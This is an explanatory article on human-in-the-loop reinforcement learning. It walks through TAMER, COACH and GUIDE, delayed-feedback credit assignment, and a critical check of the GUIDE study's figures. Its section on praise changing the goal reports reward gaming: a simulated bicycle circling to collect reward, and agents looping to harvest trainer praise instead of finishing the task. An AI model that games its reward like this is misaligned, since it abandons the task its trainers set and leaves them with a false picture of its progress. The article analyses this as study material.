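# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning with limited data: when short periods of human guidance are enough

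## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, and why use it when data are scarce?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person helps, for instance by scoring the program's actions or briefly taking over the controls. Some researchers call this interactive or collaborative reinforcement learning. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) drew on 141 papers about such feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They see its main use in tasks where rewards are rare, because a program learning such a task without help needs a great deal of experience and struggles to work out which of its actions led to a reward.

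That may not matter much in a simulated game, where the program can play millions of rounds overnight, but a robot learning on real hardware cannot run nearly as many trials in that time.

### The basic terms, with a robot and a plug

Suppose a robot arm must push a plug into a socket. The learning program that controls the arm is the *agent*. Several times a second, it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, such as camera images and readings of the arm's position. (A camera shows only part of the world, so the strict term is "observation", but OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, notes that people in the field often write "state" for both.) The agent then chooses an *action*, here a small movement of the gripper. The rule it uses to choose is its *policy*.

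After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The simplest reward for the plug is 1 when it sits in the socket and 0 otherwise. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of reward on real assembly tasks, with a trained classifier to detect success. Partial credit for getting close would give the agent more feedback, but such rewards take time to design, tend to work for only one task, and are not feasible for some complex tasks.

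The agent tries to maximise its *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an insertion 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 now, and one 100 steps away about 0.37, so the agent has a reason to be quick.

The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the discounted return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values would have nothing left to learn about the task: in each state it could pick the action with the highest Q. It has to estimate them, though, and a standard way of doing so is to nudge the estimate after every step towards

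r + γ · max Q(s′, b)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state s′. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal. In the simplest version the first successful insertion raises only the value of the final push. A later success raises the value of the movement that lined the plug up, and so on back to the start.

Most such agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which they repeatedly draw training examples. Reusing past steps lets them learn from less data, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. But if the buffer contains no successful attempts, every reward in it is zero, and replaying those steps teaches the agent nothing about where the socket is.

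### Why rare rewards make learning slow

Suppose the insertion consists of ten steps, each with two possible actions, one that is right and one that ends the attempt. The agent receives a reward only after the tenth right action. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts on average. If each attempt takes ten seconds, including resetting, the average wait for a success is nearly three hours, and slightly more than one in three agents will have no success in 1,024 attempts. With twenty steps, the average wait grows to about four months.

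If a person says "right" or "wrong" after every step, the agent can learn each of the ten actions separately instead of having to guess them all correctly in one attempt. It has two actions to choose from at each step, so if the first one it tries is wrong, the other must be right. It therefore fails at most ten times, and five times on average, before it completes the task.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of human guidance, because random behaviour is a weak baseline. An agent that remembered which actions had ended its attempts could solve this toy task just as fast alone. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* with a similar puzzle, in which a diver must choose correctly N times in a row to reach a chest. An agent that randomly varies the action that currently looks best needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts,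 while one that assumes the unopened chest holds treasure and heads for it needs at most N. This planned optimism works well when the agent can list all its states, which is impossible with camera images. Osband and colleagues proposed a randomised method partly to get round this problem. Their puzzle is still used to test exploration, for example in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026). Human guidance is therefore best seen as a substitute for clever exploration, worth having when the agent cannot explore well enough on its own.

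Whitehead (1991) analysed how a critic affects search time in tasks where the agent receives reward only at the goal and a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. An example is a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. Without a critic, the expected search time grows exponentially with the maximum distance from the goal. With a critic who immediately rewards good actions and punishes bad ones, it grows at most linearly with the number of states. This bound is inversely proportional to the probability that the critic comments on a step, so a critic who comments on a tenth of the steps makes the bound ten times larger but leaves it linear. The proofs cover a restricted class of tasks with predictable, reversible actions and a critic who is never wrong. Real tasks and people often don't meet these conditions, but the difference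 between exponential and linear growth is large enough that some of the benefit should remain.

Besides finding the goal, an agent must work out which of its actions earned the reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) isolates this second difficulty with a two-step task whose workings the agent already knows. If the agent sees only the total reward at the end of each attempt, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function, while with a reward after each step it grows only about as the square. However, the paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from end-of-attempt rewards in a broad range of other tasks.

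How often a person should give feedback depends on the form it takes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divided each attempt of H steps into m equal segments and let the agent receive one judgement per segment. Frequency matters a lot when the judgement is a thumbs up or down, which people find quick and easy to give. In that case, the paper's bound on the reward lost during learning contains the factor exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward for a step. For ten steps with r_max = 1, that factor is about 148 with one judgement on the whole attempt, 12 with two judgements and 1.6 with ten. Over a long stretch of behaviour, a single judgement of this kind is nearly always up or nearly always down, which gives the agent little information to tell good actions from bad. If the judgement is instead a numerical total of the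 rewards in the segment, dividing the attempt into more segments barely helps.

### Four kinds of human input

A person can help the agent with the plug in four main ways, and these make rather different demands.

A *demonstration* is a complete performance of the task, recorded for the agent to learn from. The person must be able to do the task through the robot's controls, which differs from doing it by hand. An *intervention* is shorter. The person takes control, corrects the arm and hands control back. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes an established line of work in which people intervene only when the learner gets into problematic or unfamiliar situations. This spares them the easy parts, but they must notice trouble in time and recover from it. Recovering a plug already jammed at an angle, for example, may be harder than inserting it cleanly from the start.

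*Evaluative feedback* asks for no steering at all. The person watches the agent act and signals how well it is doing, with a button or a slider. *Comparisons* ask for even less at any one moment: the person looks at two recorded stretches of behaviour and picks the better. The usual way to learn from such choices assumes that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

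where R is the total reward the person implicitly assigns to each. Equal totals give a coin toss; a lead of one point gives A about a 73 per cent chance. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts human judgements, to many such choices, and the agent then trains on its predictions.

*CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate form of guidance, in which the trainer picks from a few options for how the agent should change its action ("further left", in the plug example). This gives the agent more information than a bare score but does not require the trainer to know the best action.

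Judging how well a task is done generally takes less skill than doing it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) observe in *GUIDE* that demonstrations and corrections assume expert knowledge and direct control of the agent, whereas non-experts can often still tell a good strategy from a poor one. Boyuan Chen, whose laboratory at Duke University developed GUIDE, compared the trainer to a sports coach, because many coaches have guided champions without having been champions themselves (*Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets*, Duke Pratt School of Engineering, 2024).

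The analogy is fair but limited. Anyone can see a plug drifting away from its socket, but fewer people would notice the gripper pressing slightly too hard. Whitehead's bounds also assumed a critic that always knew the best action. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have given less attention to whether trainers can tell that their own feedback has worked than to how agents learn from people.

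Human judgements can also differ from a programmed reward, and they are not always worse. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) compared labels from people with labels from a simulated judge in a navigation task and found that the two disagreed 30 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement was noise, but people also often accepted paths that ended just outside the target region, which the simulated judge rejected.

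### What "limited data" means

The phrase covers at least four budgets, and a method that is frugal with one may be lavish with another.

*Prior data* are data that exist before training starts, such as recorded demonstrations, logs from other robots, or the images used to pretrain the vision network. *Practice time* is the time the agent spends acting. *Watching time* is the time a person must attend to the agent, whether or not they intervene. *Control time* is the part of watching time when the person is steering the agent.

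Luo and colleagues' robots mastered most of their tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, which is very little for robot learning. But they also started with typically 20 to 30 demonstrations and a vision network already trained on a large public image collection, and an operator could take over during training. It is reasonable to call such a system "data-efficient", but the robot's practice time doesn't measure how much of the operator's attention it needs.

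The form of the input also affects how a person can schedule the work. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, people labeled 400 recorded path segments in 12 sessions of 90 seconds each. A person labeling recordings can take breaks between sessions, unlike someone guarding a moving robot arm.

"A little guidance" can mean guidance that is *short*, ending after minutes, or *sparse*, with the person seldom acting. Sparse guidance saves a person's time only if something else decides when to call them, because otherwise they have to keep watching. For example, an operator who scores every movement of the plug for ten minutes gives short but dense guidance. A colleague who sits beside the robot for two hours and takes the controls for six minutes in all gives sparse guidance. His *intervention rate*, the share of time steps in which the person is in control,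 is 5 per cent. He steers for less time than she spends scoring, but he watches for twelve times as long. A critic who comments on every tenth step also has to watch the other nine to know when to speak.

(Sparse *rewards* are a separate matter. They describe how seldom the task itself pays out, not how seldom the person acts.)

In December 2024 Duke Pratt School of Engineering announced, based on the GUIDE study, that "human trainers are only really needed for a short period of time". The trainers in that study scored the agent continuously for ten minutes, after which a network that had learned to imitate their scores replaced them. The statement is about how long a person must watch and guide the agent. The announcement's headline, which described training through human interactions "instead of datasets", makes an independent claim about prior data. The announcement's statement also leaves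 open what the trainers are needed for. Teaching an agent to chase an opponent round a small maze may take ten minutes, but noticing that the agent has met something its training never covered can require a person to be present when it happens.

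## How does an agent learn from a person's running judgement?

When a person judges the robot arm as it searches for its socket, the agent receives a number. Suppose the arm moves the plug a centimetre to the left and the trainer responds with +1. She may mean that moving left is a good action here, or only that it is better than what the arm has been doing. Or the +1 may be a reward that the agent should add to the reward from the task itself.

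TAMER treats the number a trainer gives as a measure of how good the action was, COACH as a measure of how much better or worse it was than the agent's current behaviour, and GUIDE as a reward. The interpretation affects how far ahead the trainer has to think and whether the agent can gain more by collecting praise than by finishing the task.

### TAMER: feedback as the worth of an action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in state s. When a score h arrives, the agent moves its prediction some fraction α of the way towards it:

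Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · (h − Ĥ(s, a))

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer's feedback h is zero, the agent changes nothing, because a silent trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

TAMER's learning rule contains no future rewards. In Knox and Stone's recipe for turning a standard reinforcement learning program into a TAMER agent, the first step is to set the discount factor γ to 0. They argue that the trainer has already looked ahead. For example, she approves of moving left because she can see that it leads to the socket. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of many past actions earned a distant reward, and can use ordinary supervised learning with labels from the trainer. TAMER also ignores the task's own reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour.

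An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can still try new ones, because a trainer's disapproval lowers the score of the action it just took. Suppose the agent predicts 0.2 for moving left and 0 for moving right, and left is wrong. It moves left, and the trainer answers with −1. With a learning rate of α = 0.25, the prediction for left falls to 0.2 + 0.25 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the agent now tries right. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad.

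Knox and Stone tested this on Tetris with nine trainers, some of whom could not program. The agent used ready-made features of the board and chose where each piece would land. It made less than one placement a second, so trainers could score each one while the next piece was falling. A run lasted ten games, or about 15 minutes, and the published results come from each trainer's third run. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. One of the better earlier programs that learned a value function from scratch cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games.

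The agents didn't improve much further, however. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they could not make the agent play any better. TAMER's agents learned quickly but ended up far below the level that a genetic algorithm reached without human help. The algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games, but after 3,000 it cleared 586,103 lines per game.

In a second task, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for this task, and the gain was smaller. On average, their agents beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for about the first five attempts and then performed equally well. The agents of the five weakest trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

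In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple model of the trainer with a neural network so that the agent could learn from a game screen. They chose Atari Bowling, where the player positions a character, releases the ball and may make it spin once on its way. Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values. A few minutes of the trainer's key presses would be too little to learn what matters in them, so the researchers first trained a network on images from random play to compress screens to 100 numbers. Only the small network on top of it learned from people. The agent stored their feedback in a replay buffer and trained on it every 10 time steps, while new feedback came about every 25.

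Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving around 1,000 feedback signals. The agents' average score passed that of their trainers after seven minutes and that of a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER, also tested with nine trainers, learned nothing useful from the same images. Deep reinforcement learning programs at the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

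Bowling suits this method unusually well because only a couple of decisions per ball matter, and anyone can count the pins a few seconds later. The result supports the idea that people can judge tasks they cannot do themselves, but it comes from one game, and the 15-minute figure excludes both the trainers' practice and the images the agent saw beforehand.

### COACH: feedback as a comparison with habit

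TAMER's rule works best if a given action in a given state always gets the same score, but people probably don't score this way. For example, a swimming teacher might praise a child's doggy-paddle in the first week and correct it in the fourth.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this suspicion with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad" (walked straight through the green), "alright" (avoided the green but took a detour) or "good" (took the shortest clean route). The dog then behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, it took the detour in all three cases. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock)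 to +50 (praise and treats).

Every trainer saw the same first step in the third round, but their scores differed. Trainers of formerly bad dogs gave it +9.8 on average, trainers of alright dogs −18.3, and trainers of good dogs −10.8. People were evidently scoring the dog's progress as well as its route.

COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", builds this in by treating feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

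A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average action value in state s under the agent's current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose the arm can shove the plug at the rim of the socket (action value 2), approach at an angle (6) or line up first (10). If it nearly always shoves, V is close to 2 and the angled approach has an advantage of about +4. Once it nearly always lines up first, V is close to 10 and the angled approach has an advantage of about −4. A trainer who praises the angled approach in the first hour and scolds it in the second can therefore be applying the same standard throughout.

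The update changes the policy directly. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, then feedback f changes them by

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback in the opposite one. Many standard algorithms use the same rule but estimate the advantage with a second network, the critic. COACH replaces the critic with the human trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if a trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, repeated updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

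The dog study supports this reading only in part. A dog that took the detour in all three rounds had not departed from its habit, so its advantage was zero. Its trainers nonetheless gave it the harshest average score of the three groups, although the difference from the "good" group was not statistically significant. The score may reflect impatience with a dog that had stopped improving, which advantage does not measure. The experiment does establish that the same action can earn praise or blame depending on what came before. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found a similar drift in the recorded feedback from GUIDE's maze games, where the same person gave widely different scores to similar stretches of behaviour.

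One benefit of the advantage reading is that praise can fade. As an action becomes habitual its advantage approaches zero, and a trainer who gradually loses interest in it does no harm. In TAMER, weaker praise can undo earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which they wanted to stand still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a burst of rapid rewards, then taught it to drive at the cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. To put made-up numbers on it: if the burst had taught the robot to expect 5 for staying and it expected 3 for driving, a lone +1 drags the 5 down, perhaps below 3. Under COACH any positive score makes staying more likely. (Complete silence would have been safe under TAMER too,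 since the agent skips zeros.)

With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or shuttling between ball and cylinder, in less than two minutes each, including the time to check that they worked. With TAMER, it learned three of the five. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and they had built the robot's visual features around a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, so these results are weak evidence of what a stranger could teach a robot in two minutes in an ordinary room.

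*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks as Deep COACH. Its agents learned two tasks in the game Minecraft from screen images: walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals, which were mostly negative and came mostly early on. The trainers were again two of the paper's authors, and they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. Tests with ordinary users were left to later work.

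A policy that has become nearly certain of an action needs many negative signals before it visibly changes, and trainers give up. Arumugam and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the action probabilities close to even, so that a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely. When they ran the original COACH on the same images, it sometimes settled on one action so firmly that no amount of feedback could change it.

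### GUIDE: feedback as a reward

Neither TAMER nor COACH has an obvious place for the reward that the task already provides. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in GUIDE by the simplest possible means:

r = r_human + r_env

At each step, the agent adds the trainer's score to the environment's reward and treats the sum as an ordinary reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. GUIDE uses DDPG, which handles continuous actions such as "go to this point on the map". Trainers hover a mouse over a panel to give a score between −1 and 1 at every step, instead of pressing a key occasionally.

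Each step in one of GUIDE's maze games earns a task reward of −1. If the trainer responds to a step with +0.5, TAMER would move its prediction for that action towards 0.5, and COACH would make the action more likely. GUIDE adds the feedback to the task reward and records −0.5, so whether the action ends up with a high estimated value depends on what follows it.

The drawback of looking ahead is that the agent now treats the trainer's scores as literal amounts to add up. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the trainer's scores don't mean what the algorithm is designed to assume. They considered a trainer who reports the immediate reward of each step, one who gives 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and one who reports the advantage. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, they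 compared TAMER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that, like GUIDE, treats feedback as a reward. They analysed COACH mathematically instead, and proposed a corrected version, E-COACH.

| Algorithm | Trainer reports immediate reward | Trainer marks right or wrong | Trainer reports advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | learns | learns | learned in the test; no proof |
| TAMER | fails | learns | struggled in this test, did well in others |
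| COACH | can settle on a poor policy | can settle on a poor policy | should converge |
| E-COACH | converges | converges | converges |

If a trainer accurately reports immediate reward, every movement gets 0 until the plug goes in, and TAMER, which does not look ahead, learns nothing about how to get it there. COACH gives later steps in an attempt the same weight as earlier ones, as though there were no discounting, so it may prefer a large distant reward to a smaller, nearer one that is worth more after discounting. TAMER's failure may matter less than it seems, because Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people seldom give immediate-reward feedback.

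### Which action was the feedback about?

Under all these rules, the agent must match each score to the action it refers to, but people respond with a delay. MacGlashan and colleagues report that people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a trainer pressed the button.

Knox and Stone's answer was to spread the credit. They assume some probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and give each recent action a weight equal to the probability that it was the target. Deep TAMER does much the same with a flat distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. If an action began at time t₁ and ended at t₂, and the feedback came at time t, its weight is

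w = (the part of the interval from t₁ to t₂ that lies 0.2 to 4 seconds before t) ÷ 3.8

and the network then reduces the weighted error w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)² for each action separately.

In Bowling, agents learned better with the flat distribution of credit than with the bell-like one that Knox and Stone had suggested, although Warnell and colleagues compared just nine trainers with eight others. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving feedback, 2 to 4 seconds after the decision that mattered. The flat distribution puts 53 per cent of the credit that far back, and the bell-like one only about 1 per cent.

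In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues instead assume a constant delay, shifting all feedback back by 2 seconds in Bowling and by 1 second in the two maze games. They chose these values by trying the games themselves. A constant delay is reasonable when the trainer gives a continuous stream of scores, since there is no single key press to match to an earlier moment. But it assumes that every trainer reacts as fast as the researchers did, and equally fast throughout.

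Feedback can be credited to the wrong movement. Suppose the arm makes a new movement every half second. It jerks the plug away from the socket between 0 and 0.5 seconds, moves back between 0.5 and 1.0, then continues in the right direction. The trainer notices the jerk at 0.3 seconds and presses "bad" at 1.3.

If the arm jerks at 0.3 seconds and the trainer presses the button at 1.3 seconds, an agent that doesn't adjust for the delay penalizes the good movement the arm is making at 1.3 seconds. Shifting the feedback back by a constant 1 second penalizes the jerk instead. But if the trainer hesitates and presses at 1.7 seconds, the same shift penalizes the movement at 0.7 seconds, when the arm is correcting its mistake, and the arm learns not to make that correction.

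Deep TAMER's window does not depend on one exact delay, but it spreads the blame over many movements. For the press at 1.3 seconds, the window runs from well before the jerk to 1.1 seconds. The jerk receives 13 per cent of the weight, the recovery another 13 per cent, the next movement 3 per cent and everything before the jerk the remaining 71 per cent. Repetition corrects most of the misplaced blame, because the earlier movements differ from one occasion to the next while the jerk is always there. But the recovery follows every jerk, so it is blamed each time, and only praise on other occasions can correct that.

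Something like this seems to have happened when Arumugam and colleagues trained a Deep TAMER agent to patrol the room in Minecraft. The credit windows of successive signals overlapped, so scores meant for turning left were also applied to turning right, and vice versa. The agent ended up alternating between the two. Narrowing the window does not solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues cut it to between 0.2 and 1 second in the version of Deep TAMER they used for comparison in their maze games. In the example of the plug, that window would put 25 per cent of the blame on the jerk and 62 per cent on the recovery.

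Treating feedback as a reward gives some protection against credit that arrives late. If the penalty falls on the recovery, it still lowers the value of the jerk, because the jerk led to the state where the penalty came. This doesn't help when the shift is too long, because the penalty then falls on the movement before the jerk and doesn't lower the jerk's value.

The Tetris experiment avoided most of these problems because the game was slow enough for trainers to judge each piece while the next one fell. Slowing the agent down, as Arumugam and colleagues did with their game, may help more than a better model of reaction times, but it isn't an option for a robot that has to catch or balance something.

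### When praise changes the goal

An agent that learns to maximise its total praise may keep collecting praise instead of finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an early case in which researchers trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

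The arithmetic of such a loop is simple. With γ = 0.99, praise of +1 at every step, for ever, is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, an agent that maximises its return will avoid the goal whenever it can collect more by continuing to earn praise. This can happen even if the trainer doesn't praise every movement. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for each right movement and 0 for each wrong one, and the socket is five movements away. Going straight there earns 4.9 in discounted praise, plus at most 10 for the goal, while alternating forever between one movement forward and one back earns 50. Shah and colleagues' proof that right-or-wrong marks lead to the right policy avoids this problem by adding up the marks forever, as if the trainer kept approving after the agent reached the goal. The proof no longer holds if training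 stops at the goal.

Trainers make the problem worse by giving more positive than negative reward, as Knox and Stone observed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. When the discount factor is high, this creates "positive circuits", in which the agent repeats behavior to keep collecting reward. TAMER avoids them by setting the discount factor, γ, to 0, so the agent has no reason to seek future reward. But the trainer then has to account for the long-term effects of each action when judging it.

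Is there a way to add guidance without changing what the agent ought to do? Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell answered this in 1999 with a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, such as how close the plug is to the socket. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

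F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Then every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal.

This is because the potentials in the bonuses cancel. Over a whole attempt, the agent collects F from the first step, γ times F from the second, and so on. In this sum, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does. Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping lowers the action value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change.

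In the bicycle example, ignoring discounting for simplicity, the agent now gains 3 for each step towards the goal and loses 3 for each step away from it, so the total bonus for a full circle is zero. Brown University (2024) gives this as the intuition behind the theorem in its lecture slides. It adds that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, meaning that a bonus without this form will change the best policy in some task.

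The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average, its advantage relative to the best action available, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. An agent could then choose well while looking only one step ahead, as TAMER does. A perfect trainer would, in a sense, supply this reward, but finding the ideal potential amounts to solving the task. Rougher potentials may help less than hoped. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested them on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although learning was less sensitive to the size of the bonuses than with ordinary shaping.

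Live human feedback doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. To satisfy it, a trainer would have to subtract as much reward for each retreat as she gave for the advance, and score the same movement the same way throughout the session. The virtual dog's trainers did not manage this over three short rounds. GUIDE adds the trainer's feedback directly to the task reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its agents still pursue the original goal.

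Its tasks still happen to be well protected against loops. Bowling ends after ten rolls whatever the agent does. In the two maze games, finding the treasure or catching the opponent earns 10 points, and each step loses the agent 1 point, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a time penalty. A trainer's score cannot exceed 1, so even constant praise at the maximum score only cancels the penalty. The games also stop after 15 seconds, but this limit alone would not have been enough. At about two scores a second, the rate that Ji and Chen's description of the data implies, 15 seconds of uninterrupted praise would be worth 26 points without the penalty, more than the 10 for succeeding.

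This protection depends on the numbers chosen. If the panel had run from −2 to 2, the agent would again have gained by repeating the loop. Even with the penalty in place, praise can change which route is best. An agent that receives full praise at every step has little reason to hurry, because one more step lowers its return by only about 0.1 through discounting, compared with 1.1 when no one is praising it. A trainer can also make a longer route better than a shorter one. If she gives +1 throughout a 20-step route and −1 throughout a 5-step route to the same treasure, the long route has a return of 8.3 and the short one −0.2. The agent will learn to take the long route whether she has good reason to prefer it or has misread the map.

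## What do ten minutes of feedback achieve, and can learning go on without the person?

Most experiments that taught an agent through live feedback used a few trainers, some of whom had designed the method. For GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such feedback also works when it comes from outsiders. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games, paid them $20 a session and asked them only to judge how well the agent was doing.

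### The GUIDE experiment

Each person trained an agent in three games. Bowling was a modified version of the Atari game from the Deep TAMER study. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze and sees only the parts of the map it has uncovered. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases an opponent that follows simple rules, such as moving away when the agent comes near. In both mazes, the agent only picks the next point to visit and a conventional planning program moves it there, so it has to learn where to look but not how to get around obstacles.

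The trainer scored the agent without a pause for ten minutes. At about two scores a second, that makes some 1,200 scores. An attempt in the mazes lasts at most 15 seconds, so the trainer judged roughly 40 attempts or more. The guidance was short but dense. The agent then trained for another ten minutes on scores from a network that had learned to imitate the trainer. (Ji and Chen, who later reused the recordings, give the feedback time for Bowling as five minutes, so the figure of ten is safest for the mazes.)

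To see what the person added, Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPG, the learning algorithm inside GUIDE, using only the task's own reward. They compared SAC, another standard algorithm, and a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. In the mazes, they gave DDPG a reward that experts had designed for every step. The agent earned it for uncovering new ground while the target was out of sight, and for getting closer once the target was in view. They treated this agent as an upper bound because its guidance had no noise or delay.

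In Bowling all the methods scored about the same, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's and up to 50 per cent higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached the level of the unaided algorithms in half the training time.

The paper switches between "percent" and "points" when it compares success rates. From a base of 40 per cent, a gain of 30 percentage points gives 70 per cent, while a gain of 30 per cent gives 52. The paper probably means points, since it puts the lead over Deep TAMER for all 50 trainers at up to 40 points. That lead is also smaller than 50, which suggests that the leads of 30 and 50 come from the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, whose results the researchers plotted separately.

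If GUIDE needed ten minutes to reach the level DDPG reached in twenty, the trainer gave ten minutes of attention to save ten minutes of computer time. That is hardly worthwhile for a game on a desktop computer, where the agent can play for longer, but it could be for a robot whose practice is slow or wears out parts. The higher success rate is more valuable than the time saved, provided that the advantage lasts when the unaided agent gets more time.

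Part of the benefit seems to come from early exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 best test-takers, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the treasure maze faster than DDPG's, but by the end of training both explored at a similar rate. This fits the view that human guidance substitutes for clever exploration, though it explains an early advantage better than a lasting one.

### Checking the published figures

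Before the games, every trainer took six short cognitive tests. In one, they clicked when the screen changed colour, and in another, they picked out the one shape that could not be a rotated copy of another. Trainers who did well on the tests tended to produce better agents, and the two tests with shapes best predicted how well the agents performed.

The paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between test ranking and agent performance, with a p-value of 0.001. This is impossible, because a Pearson correlation always lies between −1 and 1. A misplaced decimal point wouldn't explain the p-value, since a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would have a p-value far below one in a million, while a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Some link probably exists, since the agents of the 15 best test-takers did better than average, but its strength is unknown.

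Six tests and three games also make 18 pairs, so about one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. At least one link has a plausible mechanism. People with quicker reflexes tended to train better agents in Hide-and-Seek, and GUIDE assumes that everyone in that game responds exactly one second late, so a slow trainer's scores are matched to the wrong moves more often. The announcement by Duke Pratt School of Engineering went further, reporting that spatial reasoning and rapid decision-making influenced how well people guided the agent, and raising the possibility that training could enhance such abilities. The study offers no evidence that practice with shape puzzles would make anyone a better trainer.

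The announcement also describes the 30 per cent as a gain over the best existing human-guided methods, whereas the paper reports it as a gain over plain reinforcement learning. The paper's figure for the gain over Deep TAMER, the human-guided rival, is 50 per cent, so the announcement understates GUIDE's lead. That lead is harder to interpret because Deep TAMER does not use the task's reward. Some of GUIDE's advantage may therefore come from the 10 points for finding the treasure rather than from better use of the trainer.

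### How a network takes over from the trainer

At every step of the guided phase, GUIDE stores what the agent saw, what it did and the score f that the trainer gave. While the agent learns, a second network, the reward model Ĥ(s, a), learns to predict the score by reducing the error

‖f − Ĥ(s, a)‖

To keep the network from merely memorising, GUIDE withholds one attempt in five from this training and stops when the error on the withheld attempts no longer improves. When the trainer leaves, the network's prediction replaces her score in the agent's reward, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. No new human scores come in, so the network that predicts them stays fixed while the agent reaches situations the trainer never saw.

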